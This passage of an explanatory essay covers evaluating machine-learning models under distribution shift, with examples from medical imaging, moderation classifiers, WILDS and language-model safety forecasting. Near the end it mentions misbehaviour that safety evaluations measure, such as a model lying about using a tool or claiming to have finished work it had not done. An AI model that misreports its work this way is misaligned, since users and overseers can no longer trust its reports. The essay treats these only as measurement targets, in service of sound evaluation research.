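The 78.2% is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers used target labels to identify the best validator in each scenario. A hospital without labels would have to pick a validator in advance and would probably do worse. Combining the choices of all the validators avoids this problem but sometimes fails badly. In one chest X-ray scenario, the combination was 55.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the best single validator's choice.

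The oracle figure is also somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues chose the oracle model and measured its accuracy on the same target images, only about 100 of them in each brain-scan scenario. With well over a thousand candidates, the top score must be partly due to luck. But luck can't explain most of the gap between the oracle and the best validator, which still averaged 5.6 points in the six scenarios with larger image sets.

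The small labelled sets left a gap because they measure each model imprecisely. For a model that is right 85% of the time, accuracy measured on 25 scans has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Labels can also be expensive. In the largest X-ray collection, 1% is over 260 images and 5% is about 1,300.

### Why validators fail across algorithms

Xiong and colleagues found that the same validator could rank one algorithm's models well and another's in reverse. In one eye-image scenario, the BNM validator's scores had a rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's models and −0.42 for another's.

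Comparing models from different algorithms was harder still. In one brain-scan scenario, ranking models by their error on source data gave a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm but −0.04 when the researchers pooled models from all the algorithms. The pooled figure covers only the ten models with the highest validator scores from each algorithm. Such a narrow selection tends to weaken a correlation, so the two figures exaggerate the difference.

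The failure likely occurs because algorithms affect a validator's score in ways unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a validator gives higher scores to models that make confident predictions. Algorithm P trains its models to be confident, and three of them, with accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. Algorithm Q does not, and three of its models, with accuracies of 82%, 85% and 88%, score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. The validator ranks each algorithm's models correctly, but across all six it gives the highest score to the model with 80% accuracy instead of the one with 88%.

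In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that a validator may favour algorithms whose training objective resembles its own formula. They therefore use each validator only to compare models trained with the same algorithm, selecting one model per algorithm. They average the selected models' predictions to produce provisional labels for the target images, then choose the model that agrees most with those labels. Over seven scenarios, the method's choices averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for oracle selection. The method would fail if most of the selected models made the same mistakes.

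The difficulty also arises outside medical imaging. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 validators on 21 shifts between sets of ordinary pictures. Models chosen by the best validator averaged 66.3% accuracy, compared with 25.9% for the worst and 69.9% for oracle selection. Choosing by accuracy on source data gave 65.6%. Ericsson et al. also point out that many earlier papers had tuned their methods on the target test labels, which made adaptation look more effective than it would be in practice.

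*PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) proposes a score for choosing a source domain and a pretrained network before any adaptation. The score measures how much closer each target example is to the centre of its nearest source class than to the centre of the second nearest. On several image benchmarks, it correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation. The method relies on the assumption that examples of the same class lie close together whatever their domain, and the score would be just as high if every target example were close to the wrong class.

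### Confidence and agreement

A validator's score ranks models but generally does not say how often they will be wrong. For that, a tester can use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If a model is 80% confident on average and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, it should be right about 80% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so testers first adjust the confidence on labelled source data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, build on three ways to do this:

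- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the source data.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the gap between confidence and accuracy. If Model A is 92% accurate on the source data but 97% confident, the tester subtracts 5 points. An average confidence of 91% in the chat then gives an estimated accuracy of 86%.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the threshold that 92% of source messages exceed. If 85% of chat messages exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

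A model's average confidence can match its accuracy on source data and still give a wrong estimate of its accuracy on the target. If Model A's confidence averaged 80% on short messages and 95% on long ones, matching its accuracy on each, its average confidence in the chat would be 84.5%, which is its actual accuracy there. If its confidence averaged 92% on both, it would also match the overall accuracy on source data, but the estimate for the chat would be 92%, which is too high.

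Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, calibrates each predicted class separately and averages several measures of confidence. On three image classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. They chose different combinations of measures for different tasks and metrics, so its estimates might be less accurate for a new user. Most of the shifts were artificial changes such as noise and blur, although one task used skin images from seven other collections.

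The tool was much less reliable for other metrics, with errors of 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, so the company could not use it to predict how many false alarms to expect. Li and colleagues recommend checking its precision estimates against a modest labelled sample when the positive class is very rare.

MOVAL is designed for changes in image acquisition, such as a new scanner, and assumes that the labelling rule and the patient population stay the same. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods stop matching accuracy under distribution shift. In the chat, a classifier could confidently pass "you people are useless" because passing it was correct on the forum, and its confidence would not show that the rule had changed.

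Disagreement between two models also gives a lower limit on their average error. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Models A and B disagree on about 23% of chat messages, so their error rates must add up to at least that much, which means they average at least 11.5%. Their actual average is about 13%, because both are wrong on nearly 2% of messages. This limit holds under any shift, but it can be far too low when the models make the same mistakes, as they would if both had learned the forum's rule for abuse.

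In 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate target accuracy itself, rather than only a lower limit on it. When many neural networks' accuracies in the source and target domains fall on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of those networks make the same prediction often fall on nearly the same line. A tester can measure this agreement without labels, use it to find the line, and then estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. The tester has to assume that the two lines match, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

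### Spending a small label budget

Labels from the chat avoid concept shift because moderators assign them by the chat's own rule. The simplest way to use a small labeling budget is to label a random sample. Active testing and prediction-powered inference are designed to give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

In active testing, evaluators label more of the messages that are likely to affect the estimate, then use weights to correct for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest does. A random sample of 500 messages would contain about 350 short ones and 150 long ones. Model A's errors vary more on short messages, so the best split is about 405 short and 95 long. This split lowers the variance of the estimate by 9%, which is equivalent to labelling about 550 random messages.

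Bigger gains require better predictions of where the model will fail. Active testing usually gets these from a surrogate, a second model that estimates the loss on each unlabelled example. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that, with 70 labels, its method reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to 28% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 27 more labels to match a 28% reduction.

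A poor surrogate can make active testing worse than random sampling. This happened on two image datasets in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), probably because the surrogate tracked the true losses badly. The estimate becomes less precise but not biased, as with inaccurate risk scores at Pinterest.

Prediction-powered inference starts with a cheap source of labels, such as a language model, and uses a random sample of human labels to correct it:

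estimate = error by cheap labels on all messages + (error by human labels − error by cheap labels) on the sample

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 chat messages, and Model A gets 13.0% wrong by those labels. The moderators then label 500 of the messages. On those 500, Model A has 80 errors (16.0%) by the moderators' labels and 66 (13.2%) by the language model's. The estimate of Model A's error rate is 13.0% + 16.0% − 13.2% = 15.8%.

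Because the correction removes the language model's average bias, the estimate is sound even if the model's labels are inaccurate. It becomes more precise only if those labels track the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the losses under the two sets of labels, a version that adjusts the weight given to the model's labels can reduce the variance to as little as about 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human labels alone. At that limit, 500 human labels give the same precision as about 1,390 would alone if ρ = 0.8, but only about 550 if ρ = 0.3.

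Cheap labels from a language model can be quite poor. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbot answers was better and agreed with human raters 68% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict where the model and the raters would agree. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), an estimate based only on the model's judgments is biased, and one based only on the small human sample is noisy. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) still treats expert ratings as the standard for checking a model's ratings in areas such as safety assessment and mental health.

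*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that testers choose which items to label without looking at earlier results. Active testing deliberately violates this assumption. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined the two methods by applying active testing's weights to the difference between the true loss and a multiple of the predicted loss. In 1,000 trials on each of several datasets, with up to 500 labels, the combination usually had a lower error than random sampling or active testing alone, though one version did no better than random sampling on one image dataset. With very few labels, filling in the missing losses with a surrogate's predictions was sometimes more accurate, but that estimate is biased and lacks a reliable confidence interval.

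### Matching the method to the shift

The company should label a random sample of about 200 chat messages before trying anything more elaborate. If the weighted score from the old test data falls well outside the margin of error of the score on this sample, at least one assumption behind the weighting is wrong. If the two scores agree, the weighted score becomes more credible, though a sample this small can miss a modest concept shift.

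| Method | Data needed | Suitable shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs | Covariate shift with good overlap | Biased under concept shift; imprecise with large weights |
| Correction from the share flagged | Known sensitivity and specificity, unlabelled target inputs | Label shift | Fragile when the class is rare |
| Ulichney and Coston's estimator | Source data with some labels missing, unlabelled target inputs | Covariate shift combined with selective labelling | Biased if unrecorded factors affect who gets a label |
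| Label-free validators | Several candidate models, unlabelled target inputs | Mild shifts, when choosing among one algorithm's models | Unreliable across algorithms; no validator works everywhere |
| Calibrated confidence | Labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs | New devices or recording conditions, with the same labelling rule | Confident mistakes; poor estimates of precision |
| Agreement between models | Several models, unlabelled target inputs | Shifts on which the models make different mistakes | Misses the mistakes they share |
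| Random labelled sample | Perhaps 200 or more target labels | Any, including concept shift | Few examples of rare classes |
| Active testing | Some target labels, a large unlabelled pool, a good surrogate | Any, including concept shift | Can be worse than random sampling if the surrogate is poor |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of target labels, cheap labels for a large pool | Any, including concept shift | Little gain if the cheap labels track the human ones badly |

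## Explaining a gap between test score and performance in use

Suppose the company launched Model A because its error on the pooled test set was 8%, then measured an error of about 16% on labelled chat messages. A larger model, more forum posts and more chat messages would each fix a different problem, and these two scores alone don't show which problem the company has.

### Comparing four sets

Ng measures the error on four sets: the training data, source data that the model did not train on, a target development set and a target test set. Human error serves as an estimate of the lowest error anyone could expect. With invented figures for Model A, the comparison looks like this:

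| Data | Error | Increase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source messages, judged by people | 3% | | |
| Source messages used for training | 6% | 3 points | Underfitting |
| Held-out source messages | 8% | 2 points | Poor generalization within the sources |
| Chat development set | 15.5% | 7.5 points | Mismatch between the sources and the chat |
| Chat test set | 16% | 0.5 points | Overfitting to the development set |

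Error rises most between the held-out source messages and the chat. Labelling more forum posts would mainly reduce the 2-point increase, so it would be a poor use of the moderators' time. A model can also have several problems at once. In one of Ng's examples, a cat detector has errors of 10% on its training data, 11% on held-out source data and 20% on the development set, so it has both underfitting and data mismatch.

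The last increase in the table is too small to interpret. If the development set has 1,500 messages from 75 customers, the test set has 2,500 from 125, and messages from the same customer are as correlated as before, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 points.

To understand a mismatch, Ng suggests going through about 100 development examples by hand. In his example, a speech recognition system makes most of its mistakes on clips recorded in cars, while most of its training clips have a quiet background. If the training data include a few car clips, the team can also compare the error on those with the error on held-out car clips. A low error on the training clips and a high error on the held-out ones would suggest that more car recordings would help.

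### Shift or difficulty?

The 7.5-point gap may exist because the chat is harder to classify, rather than because the classifier was trained on the wrong data. For example, a classifier that sees one message at a time couldn't reliably judge "right back at you", whatever data it was trained on.

Koh and colleagues make this argument with pictures of wheat fields. Their task is to find the heads of wheat in a picture, and the training pictures come from Europe while the test pictures come from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. If the test fields were denser, a model could do worse on them even if it had trained on nothing else. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the evaluation data fixed and changing the training data. They describe three main comparisons:

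- **Test-to-test:** train a second model on target data only and test both models on the same target test set. This isolates the effect of the shift, but a fair comparison requires as much target training data as source training data, which hardly anyone has.
- **Mixed-to-test:** train the second model on a mixture of source and target data, keeping the total amount about the same. This needs less target data, but the second model has to fit both domains and may do slightly worse on the target than a specialist would.
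- **Train-to-train:** keep the original model and test it on held-out source data. This is the cheapest comparison, and the company's 8% is an example of it, but it cannot separate shift from difficulty unless the two domains are equally hard.

Suppose the company trains a second model on its sources plus some chat messages. The gap then splits into two parts:

15.5% − 8% = (15.5% − second model's chat error) + (second model's chat error − 8%)

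Shift explains the part of the gap that better-matched training data removes, and the rest may be due to chat messages being harder. If training on that data lowers the error rate on chat messages from 15.5% to 14%, shift explains only 1.5 of the 7.5 points. If the error rate falls to 9%, shift explains 6.5 points.

The first part is only a lower limit when target data are scarce. A thousand chat messages among 100,000 others may teach the model little about the chat, so an error of 14% could mean that the chat is hard or that the model needs more chat messages to train on. To help tell which, the company can train with 250, 500 and 1,000 chat messages and see whether the error is still falling.

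Ng proposes two checks that take less work. The first is to measure human error on the target data. If people make mistakes on 3% of source messages but 9% of chat messages, the chat messages are probably harder for everyone. The second is to add some target data to the training set and measure the model's error on those same examples. If the error is 6%, the same as on its source training data, the model can fit the chat messages about as easily as the source messages.

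### The scores in WILDS

Koh and colleagues applied these comparisons to WILDS. The table gives their 2021 results on four of its datasets for models they trained in the standard way.

| Dataset and shift | Metric | Comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat: new regions | Accuracy, averaged over domains | Mixed-to-test | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| FMoW: satellite images from later years | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6% | 32.3% |
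| iWildCam: new camera traps | Macro-F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2% | 70.3% |

For the wheat and satellite images, both scores come from target data, so the difficulty of that data cannot explain the gaps of 13.7 and 16.3 points. The comparison for camera traps is weaker in principle, but it is reasonable because Koh and colleagues divided hundreds of cameras at random and had little reason to expect images from the new cameras to be harder.

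The hospital comparison is less reliable. Miller and colleagues note that the in-distribution test patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which may have inflated the 93.2%. The 85,054 patches from the new hospital all came from ten slides, so they amount to far fewer than 85,054 independent samples.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on features from a network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. The best was 97.3% accurate at Camelyon17's new hospital without training on any of its slides. So the hospital's slides were not intrinsically hard to classify, which the 2021 comparison could not show.

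The choice of classifier still affected accuracy. Two others using the same features were only 84.8% and 81.1% accurate at the new hospital. The first had an AUC of 0.994, slightly above the most accurate classifier's 0.992, so it ranked the patches just as well. But at the standard threshold it missed 30.4% of the tumour patches. Since half the test patches contain tumour, those misses account for practically all of its 15.2% error, and a lower threshold would have removed much of that error.

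Without the pretrained features, accuracy still drops at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch with the earlier method. The network was 96.6% accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at two new ones.

Progress on the other datasets has been slower. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 49.6% on familiar camera traps and 38.1% on new ones. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports 51.7% and 39.3% for another way of fine-tuning the same type of CLIP model. Later models have narrowed the gap from 16 points to about 12. On the satellite images, Morelli and colleagues' model reached 42.8% in the worst region, up from 32.3%. These are mid-sized models, so larger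 ones may do better.

Morelli and colleagues also report an in-distribution accuracy of 69.2% for the satellite images, averaged over all regions. Subtracting the worst region's 42.8% from that average would mix the effect of later years with differences between regions. The largest gap in WILDS, between 92.2% average accuracy on online comments and 56.0% for the worst demographic group, has a similar weakness because some groups' comments may be harder to judge.

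Because WILDS includes only datasets with large drops, these gaps don't indicate how large a drop to expect on other datasets. According to Stanford AI Lab, the WILDS project also examined data on driving, policing and computational biology, but either found no substantial drop or traced the differences in performance to something other than distribution shift.

### Telling test data from live data

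Once the company knows that shift matters, it has to find out what changed. One way is to train a classifier to tell old test messages from live chat messages. The company mixes equal numbers of each and splits the mix in half, keeping each customer's messages in the same half. It trains the classifier on one half and uses it to predict the origin of the messages in the other.

If the two sets had the same distribution, the classifier would be right about 50% of the time. In the running example, it could reach 75% by labeling every short message "chat" and every long one "test set", since 70% of chat messages are short and 80% of test messages are long. The company can then match the sets on length and retrain the classifier. If its accuracy drops to about 50%, length was the only difference it could detect. If it stays well above 50%, someone should read the messages it classifies with the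 highest confidence.

Leinonen and colleagues ran this kind of check on the five sources in their ECG study. They trained a neural network on 70% of the recordings to predict each recording's source and tested it on the rest.

| Information given to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the largest source) | 42.4% |
| Diagnoses only | 62.5% |
| ECG signal, age and sex | 96.9% |
| ECG signal, age, sex and diagnoses | 97.3% |

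The 62.5% shows that the sources differed in how often each diagnosis occurred. But the signals, ages and sexes identified the source far better, and adding the diagnoses to these hardly helped. The differences could come from the patients, the recording equipment or the length of the recordings, and accuracy alone does not show which.

### Changed inputs or changed labels

If the company has labels from both domains, it can also compare errors by subgroup. In the earlier case, the chat's stricter rule raised Model A's error on short messages to 30% and its overall error in the chat to 22.5%, which is 14.5 points above its error on the pooled test set. Part of that gap comes from the chat's larger share of short messages and part from the stricter rule.

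The size of each part depends on which change is calculated first. Changing the mix first adds 7.5 points, and then changing the rule adds 7. Changing the rule first adds only 2 points, because few of the test messages are short, and then changing the mix adds 12.5.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the labels on a shared distribution, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both domains, so it doesn't need to choose an order. It builds this distribution with the same kind of classifier that tells the two domains apart, giving each example a weight equal to its probability of coming from the other domain (assuming equal numbers of examples from each). An input that occurs in only one domain gets a weight of zero. No weight can exceed 1, so a few examples cannot dominate the estimate as they can with importance weights.

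In the example, a short message has a 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 78% chance of coming from the chat and a long one a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8) = 27% chance. After weighting, both sets consist of about 42% short messages. Model A's error on this mix is 11.2% under the old rule and 15.4% under the chat's rule, so the gap splits into three steps:

| Step | Error | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled test set to shared mix, old rule | 8.0% to 11.2% | 3.2 points | Inputs |
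| Old rule to chat rule, shared mix | 11.2% to 15.4% | 4.2 points | Labels |
| Shared mix to chat, chat rule | 15.4% to 22.5% | 7.1 points | Inputs |

Changed inputs account for 10.3 points and changed labels for 4.2. This breakdown measures something different from the mixed-to-test comparison. The new mix of messages raised Model A's error by 10.3 points, but that figure doesn't show whether training on chat messages would lower it. If short messages are hard for every model, most of those points will remain after such training.

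How the drop divides between the input steps can still suggest a remedy. Cai and colleagues show this with models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. One model was trained only on people aged 25 or under. Most of its drop came in the last step, from inputs that were rare or missing in training, and training on people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. Another model was trained on people of all ages, but too many of them were young. More of its drop came in the first step, and reweighting the existing data raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%.

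A difference in an unrecorded feature can look like a change in how labels relate to features. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without data on education. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Much of the drop appeared in the label step, because people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, if the company compares messages only by length, a rise in angry short messages will look like a change in the rule for abuse.

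The company can check more directly whether the labelling rule has changed by having today's moderators label a few hundred old test messages without seeing the old labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones much more often than moderators' labels differ when they relabel their own recent work, the rule has probably shifted. A change in inputs cannot explain the difference, because the messages are the same.

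Researchers can also separate the causes when they design an experiment. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested tissue classifiers on 20 transfers between five hospitals that used the same definition of a tumour, and on four transfers between datasets with different tasks. Training on more source labels generally made the classifiers' confidence more accurate at the new hospitals, but between two of the datasets with different tasks, it made several classifiers' confidence much less accurate. Those two datasets also differed in tissue type and place of collection, so the change of task may not be the only reason. The result is still a reason to find out what changed before collecting more source labels.

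A performance drop that is small on average can still be large for some customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that separates the part of a drop caused by changes in inputs from the part caused by changes in labels, then searches for subgroups where either part is large. The user must decide in advance the minimum subgroup size and drop that matter. A company that searches many subgroups should still use new messages to confirm what it finds.

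### When a detectable shift does no harm

A difference that a classifier can detect may not affect the model's errors. Order numbers, for example, could let the classifier identify nearly every chat message without changing any of an abuse detector's decisions.

Large samples also make trivial changes easy to detect. If the share of short messages rose from 70% to 72%, a sample of about 8,000 messages from each period would usually reveal it. Model B's error is 12% on short messages and 8% on long ones, so the change would raise its overall error by only 0.08 percentage points.

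In the ECG study, the sources were easy to tell apart, yet a logistic regression model trained on the American source had a slightly higher average macro-AUC on the other four sources than its cross-validation estimate. Its micro-AUC was lower than estimated, so whether the shift did harm depends partly on the metric. The model used only 20 measurements from each ECG, plus age and sex, so many of the differences that identified the sources may have been missing from its input.

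The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Cai and colleagues examined an adaptation method that makes source and target features similar. On the satellite images, it reduced the part of the drop due to changed features, as intended. But after adaptation, the same features went with different labels in the two domains, and the network was no more accurate on the target than an ordinary network. A team that checked only whether the features matched would have thought the problem was solved.

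### Refreshing the test set

A test set is worth refreshing when a change could affect a decision, such as which model to use or where to set the threshold. If only the share of short messages has changed, the company can reweight its existing test messages. If the policy has changed, it can relabel them. It needs new messages when customers start writing about something the old set does not cover, or when the team has used the test set so often that its scores have influenced the choice of model.

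A small random sample of live messages shows whether performance has changed enough to investigate. Suppose the company has switched to Model B, which has a 10.8% error rate, and labels 200 messages a month, each from a different customer. If the error rate rises to 16%, one month's sample will fall outside the expected range about 60% of the time, and three months' samples combined will do so more than 95% of the time.

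Replacing the test set makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose Model B has an error of 10.8% on version 1 of the test set and 14.5% on version 2, so version 2 is 3.7 points harder for it. A new Model C that gets 11.5% of the version 2 messages wrong is 3 points better than Model B, but would look 0.7 points worse if Model B had been tested only on version 1. The company should therefore run at least one old model on each new version of the test set before it retires the previous version. If the policy has changed too, the company should keep both sets of labels to see how much of a change in score comes from the new rule.

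A benchmark can keep its scores comparable over time by leaving its test data unchanged. WILDS 2.0, for example, added unlabelled data to eight datasets but kept the labelled data and metrics the same. A company that tests a model on customer messages also needs newer test data, because its customers keep changing. It can freeze version 1 of its test set to track progress and use version 2 to estimate current performance. Replacing a few messages each month without changing the version number would be worse than using either version, because nobody could tell whether a change in score came from the model or the messages.

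## Language models and safety tests

The company trained its classifier on three kinds of message for a single task. Suppose it now also wants a language model to answer customers in the support chat. Developers train such models on text from many sources. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as a weighted mixture of domains, like the company's pool of forum posts, news comments and reviews, but choosing the weights for a language model is a research field in itself. Developers judge a mixture by the model's loss on held-out data, and the paper lists poor transfer from one validation set to another among the field's open problems.

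One language model may help students, programmers, patients and customers, so it has many target risks. Its replies also affect what people type next. Suppose an old assistant gets 20% of its first answers wrong, and 40% of the customers who receive a wrong answer reply angrily. Then 8% of second messages are angry. With a new assistant that gets only 5% wrong, 2% would be angry, so a test set of old conversations would contain four times as many angry second messages as it should.

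### Open-ended use and bounded workflows

Mukundan and colleagues argue that open-ended use of a language model has no well-founded input distribution. Anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible conversations, but this does not show that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the interface and the user's task, as well as the conversation so far. A benchmark average therefore cannot guarantee anything about open-ended use unless someone justifies the link between the test data and future conversations.

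Testers may be able to justify a test distribution for a bounded workflow. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and evidence that the tests match those limits. Outside such limits, they recommend testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims.

I find the argument convincing as a warning about guarantees, but it doesn't rule out forecasts. A provider can sample last month's conversations, predict how a new model will behave and check the prediction after release. But even an accurate forecast is an average over everyone who uses the product, and a hospital or a support desk needs to know how the model will behave for its own users.

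Test data therefore have to be chosen for each use. A use such as "answering customers' questions about deliveries and refunds, in English, with access to their order records" is narrow enough that the company can sample test data from its logs. The specification needs to be slightly longer than the classifier's because it must also describe the model's instructions and tools, which change what the model does. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, tried four sets of instructions on three leading models and had people rate 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions produced them. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score for giving that help but had no measurable effect on another. The company should test the model together with the prompt and tools it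 will use.

### Real conversations as test data

OpenAI can draw test data from conversations with its earlier models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues picked random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation through that message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic.

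The researchers compared this method with "challenging prompts", conversations that OpenAI had selected because they led earlier models to misbehave. Across several releases, they looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss would.

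A simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, was harder to beat. The random conversations gave a better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses web search as a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Starting from conversations with the previous model therefore did limited harm to the forecasts here, though it could do more if the new model behaved very differently.

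The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, users of the coding tool Codex and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software. If the company built its assistant on an OpenAI model, its customers would be in that last group.

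Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to ChatGPT models on Hugging Face to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. People with private or sensitive questions probably stayed away. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 of these conversations. The models' rates of misbehaviour differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by an average factor of 3.6. That match is rough but still useful when some faults are thousands of times more common than others.

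The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with longer tasks and tools as for other faults. One such fault is a model claiming to have finished work that it had not done. WildChat contains few long tasks and little tool use. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a judging model found any fault. Eleven also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two tests ranked those 11 in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973). Everyday faults may predict serious ones, but Sheahan and Carroll also consider that common faults may dominate both scores. The models also improved over time on both tests, and including clearly weaker models tends to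 raise a rank correlation.

A test built from real queries can still be unrealistic if its makers filter the queries or score the wrong thing. Vishwarupe and colleagues rated how fully eleven benchmarks cover eight aspects of interaction, such as clarifying vague requests. Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own questions, covered four aspects at least partly. Arena-Hard, which uses filtered prompts from Chatbot Arena, covered only one. WildBench came from over a million real conversations, but neither it nor the other ten benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

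### Exam scores and clinical use

The clearest evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and performance in use comes from medicine. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, re-analysed a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. When given complete descriptions, the language models named the right condition 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the models named it 34% of the time, less often than a control group using its usual resources. The models alone chose correctly where to seek care 56% of the time, compared with 44% for people using them.

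Raman and colleagues split the gap in naming conditions by changing one feature of the test at a time.

| Test | Right condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, complete case written by doctors | 95% | |
| Model alone, single message in a patient's words | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversation of several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could reproduce the first two changes, which account for 31 points. The last 30 points depend on how people use the model's advice, which only a study of people can measure. This split is approximate, because the 30 points are what remained after the first two changes and would include the effect of any other difference between the tests. The trial also differed from real use, since the participants were not describing their own illnesses.

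Hager and colleagues (2024) found that language models did well on medical licensing exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts at once, but performed up to 15% worse on patient cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. The models also had weaknesses in gathering information and choosing treatments. Current models are far stronger, so the size of the drop may be out of date. But an exam that supplies every fact still doesn't test whether a model can identify which facts to request.

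The measure of success can also be wrong. Raman and colleagues also discuss a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which a language model advised health workers who test patients for malaria and other conditions. The workers reconsidered some of their decisions and gave higher ratings to notes written with the model's help, but they did not get better at testing the patients who needed it.

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a card stating who wrote the examples, whether each contains all the necessary information, whether conversations have more than one turn, who makes the final decision and what outcome the score measures. A hospital could compare the card with its own specification line by line, and nearly every line would differ for the benchmark in Bean and colleagues' study.

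These studies do not show how often benchmark scores mislead. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases, including the Epic sepsis model, in which good scores did not lead to useful results. The cases come from medicine, education, software and law. The paper does not count comparable cases in which the scores held up.

### Do agent rankings carry over?

An agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to complete a task in several steps. People who choose an agent from a leaderboard need only its ranking, not its absolute score, to carry over to their own task. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a 2026 study by Bandel and colleagues that compared rankings across six varied benchmarks and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. The low correlations mean that a company can't choose an agent for one job by its rank on just any benchmark. They are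 not a defect in themselves, since the best agent for fixing software may not be the best at handling customer complaints.

Rankings can also change within one kind of task. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and then on hidden tests. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the public leaderboard predicted the hidden ranking somewhat or not at all. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so the public test could not separate many of them.

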